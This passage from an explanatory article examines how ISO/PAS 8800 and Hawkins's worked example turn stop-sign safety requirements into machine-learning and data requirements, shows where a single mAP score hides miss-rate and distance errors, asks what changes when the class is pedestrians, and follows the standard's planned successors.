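The third requirement, SR3, is that the system shall detect stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. Position matters because a sign beside a motorway exit may apply only to cars that are leaving. Unlike SR1 and SR2, SR3 has no percentage, so on a literal reading a single error of 1.3 metres would violate it.

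### One score for three limits

Hawkins then refines the three requirements into two for the network. MLR1 requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in detecting a stop sign. MLR2 requires the network to reach this score over listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

Mean average precision combines misses, false alarms and the fit of the boxes, so a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. The three safety requirements don't allow this. For example, a detector that never raised a false alarm and drew perfect boxes, but missed the same 10% of the signs at every threshold, would score 0.90. It would meet MLR1 but miss twice as many signs as SR1 allows.

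The score also doesn't measure error in distance. If a stop sign is 80 metres away and the detector draws a box the right size for one at 90 metres, the two boxes have an IoU of (80/90)², or about 0.79. Under the usual 0.5 rule, this counts as a match. If the car's software estimates distance from the size of the box, its estimate is off by about 10 metres, more than eight times what SR3 allows.

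Hawkins asks the team to justify the threshold by calculating distances from the video and showing that "an IOU that violates the mAP also violates the distance requirement". This would show that MLR1 never rejects a box that SR3 would accept. To show that MLR1 is strict enough, the team must prove the reverse, that any box that violates the distance requirement also fails MLR1. Checking the three limits separately would avoid this problem and probably be simpler.

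The fog tests show the purpose of the reporting duties. The selected network keeps its score of 0.90 until the artificial haze in the images reaches a strength of 0.5. MLR2 covers fog from "none" to "high", but the use case doesn't define "high" as a strength of haze. If it is 0.7, the network meets MLR2 in only part of its input space, and the AI team has to report this. Hawkins suggests that the two teams could then renegotiate the requirement so that the car operates only up to a certain level of fog.

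That is a good solution for fog, because engineers can measure visibility in metres and prevent the car from driving itself below a limit. Numbers can replace the vague words "low", "medium" and "high" without much loss.

### Replacing "stop sign" with "pedestrian"

The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016 define the road signs used in Britain, and the use case refers to them for its definition of a sign. They define how a sign should look when it is new, but the list for MLR2 includes "severe" damage, and a sign that is rusted and bent enough may become a borderline case. An annotator who is unsure about an undamaged sign can still look it up, but has no similar reference for pedestrians.

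| Step in the use case | With "stop sign" | With "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the detection distance | Calculate it from speed and braking | Works unchanged |
| Convert misses per 1,000 miles into a rate | Estimate how many signs the car meets | Depends slightly on who counts |
| Limit false detections | A detection is false if no sign is there | Undecided if a borderline figure is there |
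| Limit the position error | Compare with a fixed sign | Works if the requirement also fixes the moment of measurement |
| Score the network against labelled boxes | Annotators can consult the regulations | Depends on rulings about borderline figures |
| Test in rain, fog and glare | Repeat the scoring on altered images | The alterations work, but the scoring has the same gap |
| Match the camera used in the car | Compare cameras and resolution | Works unchanged |
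| Remove irrelevant objects from the data | Check each sign against the regulations | Has no equivalent list to check against |
| Balance the data | Collect equal numbers of each sign | Needs a list of the kinds of pedestrian |

Some of the changes arise because people move. At a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, a pedestrian covers 1.2 metres in less than a second, so a position that was correct when the camera took the picture may be out of date when the car uses it. Someone on the footway may also be in the car's path two seconds later, whereas a stop sign either applies to the car's route or doesn't. Engineers can handle both problems by adding times and distances to the requirements.

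Whether "pedestrian" includes people on scooters has little effect on the permitted miss rate, but it can determine whether a detector meets that rate. Suppose the vehicle-level analysis allows one missed pedestrian per 1,000 miles, and the car meets 500 people on foot in that distance. The permitted rate is 1 in 500, or 0.20%. If the car also meets 25 people on scooters and they count as pedestrians, the rate is 1 in 525, or 0.19%. If the detector misses one person on foot and two scooter riders, it meets the limit exactly when scooter riders don't count, but has three times the permitted number of misses when they do.

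The reporting duties may help here, although they cover a system that fails its requirements rather than a requirement that leaves a case undecided. A team could list scooter riders as a part of the input space where it can't establish conformity and report this to the people responsible for the whole car. Those people know what the brakes and the prediction software do with the class name, so they can decide how to classify the riders better than an annotator can.

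### What the data requirements specify

ISO/PAS 8800 requires teams to trace the requirements on their data sets to the AI safety requirements, much as Salay and Czarnecki proposed in 2018 for the behaviour that their rules left open. Hawkins describes the data requirements as an encoding of MLR1 and MLR2, and gives five:

- Images must be sufficiently representative of those from the car's own camera.
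- All road signs in the images must be signs found on UK roads, as defined by the 2016 regulations.
- Each box must contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it.
- There must be equal numbers of samples for each sign in the regulations.
- There must be samples for each viable combination of the weather, light and other features in MLR2.

The second requirement does most to define the category, because SR1 and MLR1 don't mention the regulations. A team that wrote the same requirement for pedestrians would have to put its definition of a pedestrian in that requirement or in the annotators' instructions, and anyone who read only the safety requirements would miss it.

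The other data requirements also have gaps. The third would accept a box around the entire image, since that contains the whole sign, so it needs a limit on size as well. The fifth depends heavily on the word "viable". Four levels each of rain, fog and glare and three levels each of the other three features give 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. The example data set has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, an average of about 1,200 per class, so an average class could not cover every combination even with one image for each. Many combinations are rare or impossible, such as strong glare in thick fog, but someone has to list the ones that matter before a reviewer can check the requirement.

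The images came from Germany, so the team removed signs that don't apply on British roads, but this couldn't add signs that exist only in Britain. The team also found too few warning signs about particular wild animals, so it merged them into one class to balance the data. This is reasonable if a driver should respond to a deer sign and a toad sign in much the same way, but it doesn't satisfy the fourth requirement as written. Merging classes of people could do more harm. A combined class of wheelchair users, prams and scooters might have as many images as the other classes but almost none of wheelchair users.

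### The unlisted animal

Data can also be incomplete because the specification omits something. *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a post by UL Solutions, which sells testing and training, gives the example of a kind of animal that is missing from the training data because the specification was insufficient. When such an animal stands on the road, the network may overlook or misidentify it, and the car may hit it. The animal's presence is the triggering condition that reveals the insufficiency of specification.

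The remedy depends on the cause. Suppose the animal is a wild boar. If the data requirements never mentioned boars, the team has to change the requirements, then collect images and retrain the network. If the requirements did mention boars but the photographers found none, the specification was adequate and the team failed to follow it. The network would make the same mistake either way, so the team can't tell the two cases apart from its outputs. Traceability from the data requirements to the data shows whether anyone had asked for boars.

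A check for missing classes works less well when a category's boundaries are undecided. A data set might contain 5,000 scooter riders, half of them labelled as pedestrians and half as something else. Nothing would be missing, and counting images by class would not reveal the problem. The team would find it only by comparing the labels given to similar-looking people.

### What follows the 2024 edition

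ISO has listed the 2024 document as due for revision since 10 February 2026. It first planned to split the successor into two parts, both again as publicly available specifications, but has abandoned both proposals. The entry for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* is at stage 00.98 (proposal for new project abandoned), dated 16 March 2026.

The work continues under a different type of document. On 3 March, about two weeks before that date, ISO recorded a new proposal for a Part 2 without "PAS" in its number. The proposal has since become an approved project for a full International Standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which ISO registered in its committee's work programme on 7 October 2026. This is almost certainly the replacement, because the subject and part number match. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts,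 reached the same stage on the same day.

Part 2 will set general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts can add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. Clause 9.5 of the 2024 document concerns supervised machine learning, so much of its content may move to one of those later parts. Part 1 will define the vocabulary for the whole series, so the committee could add a term there for a case that nobody has decided.

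DIN lists two companion reports, both begun on 2 June 2026: *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. The first could help teams choose better measures than a single combined score. In the second, an example about pedestrians would be more useful than another one about road signs.
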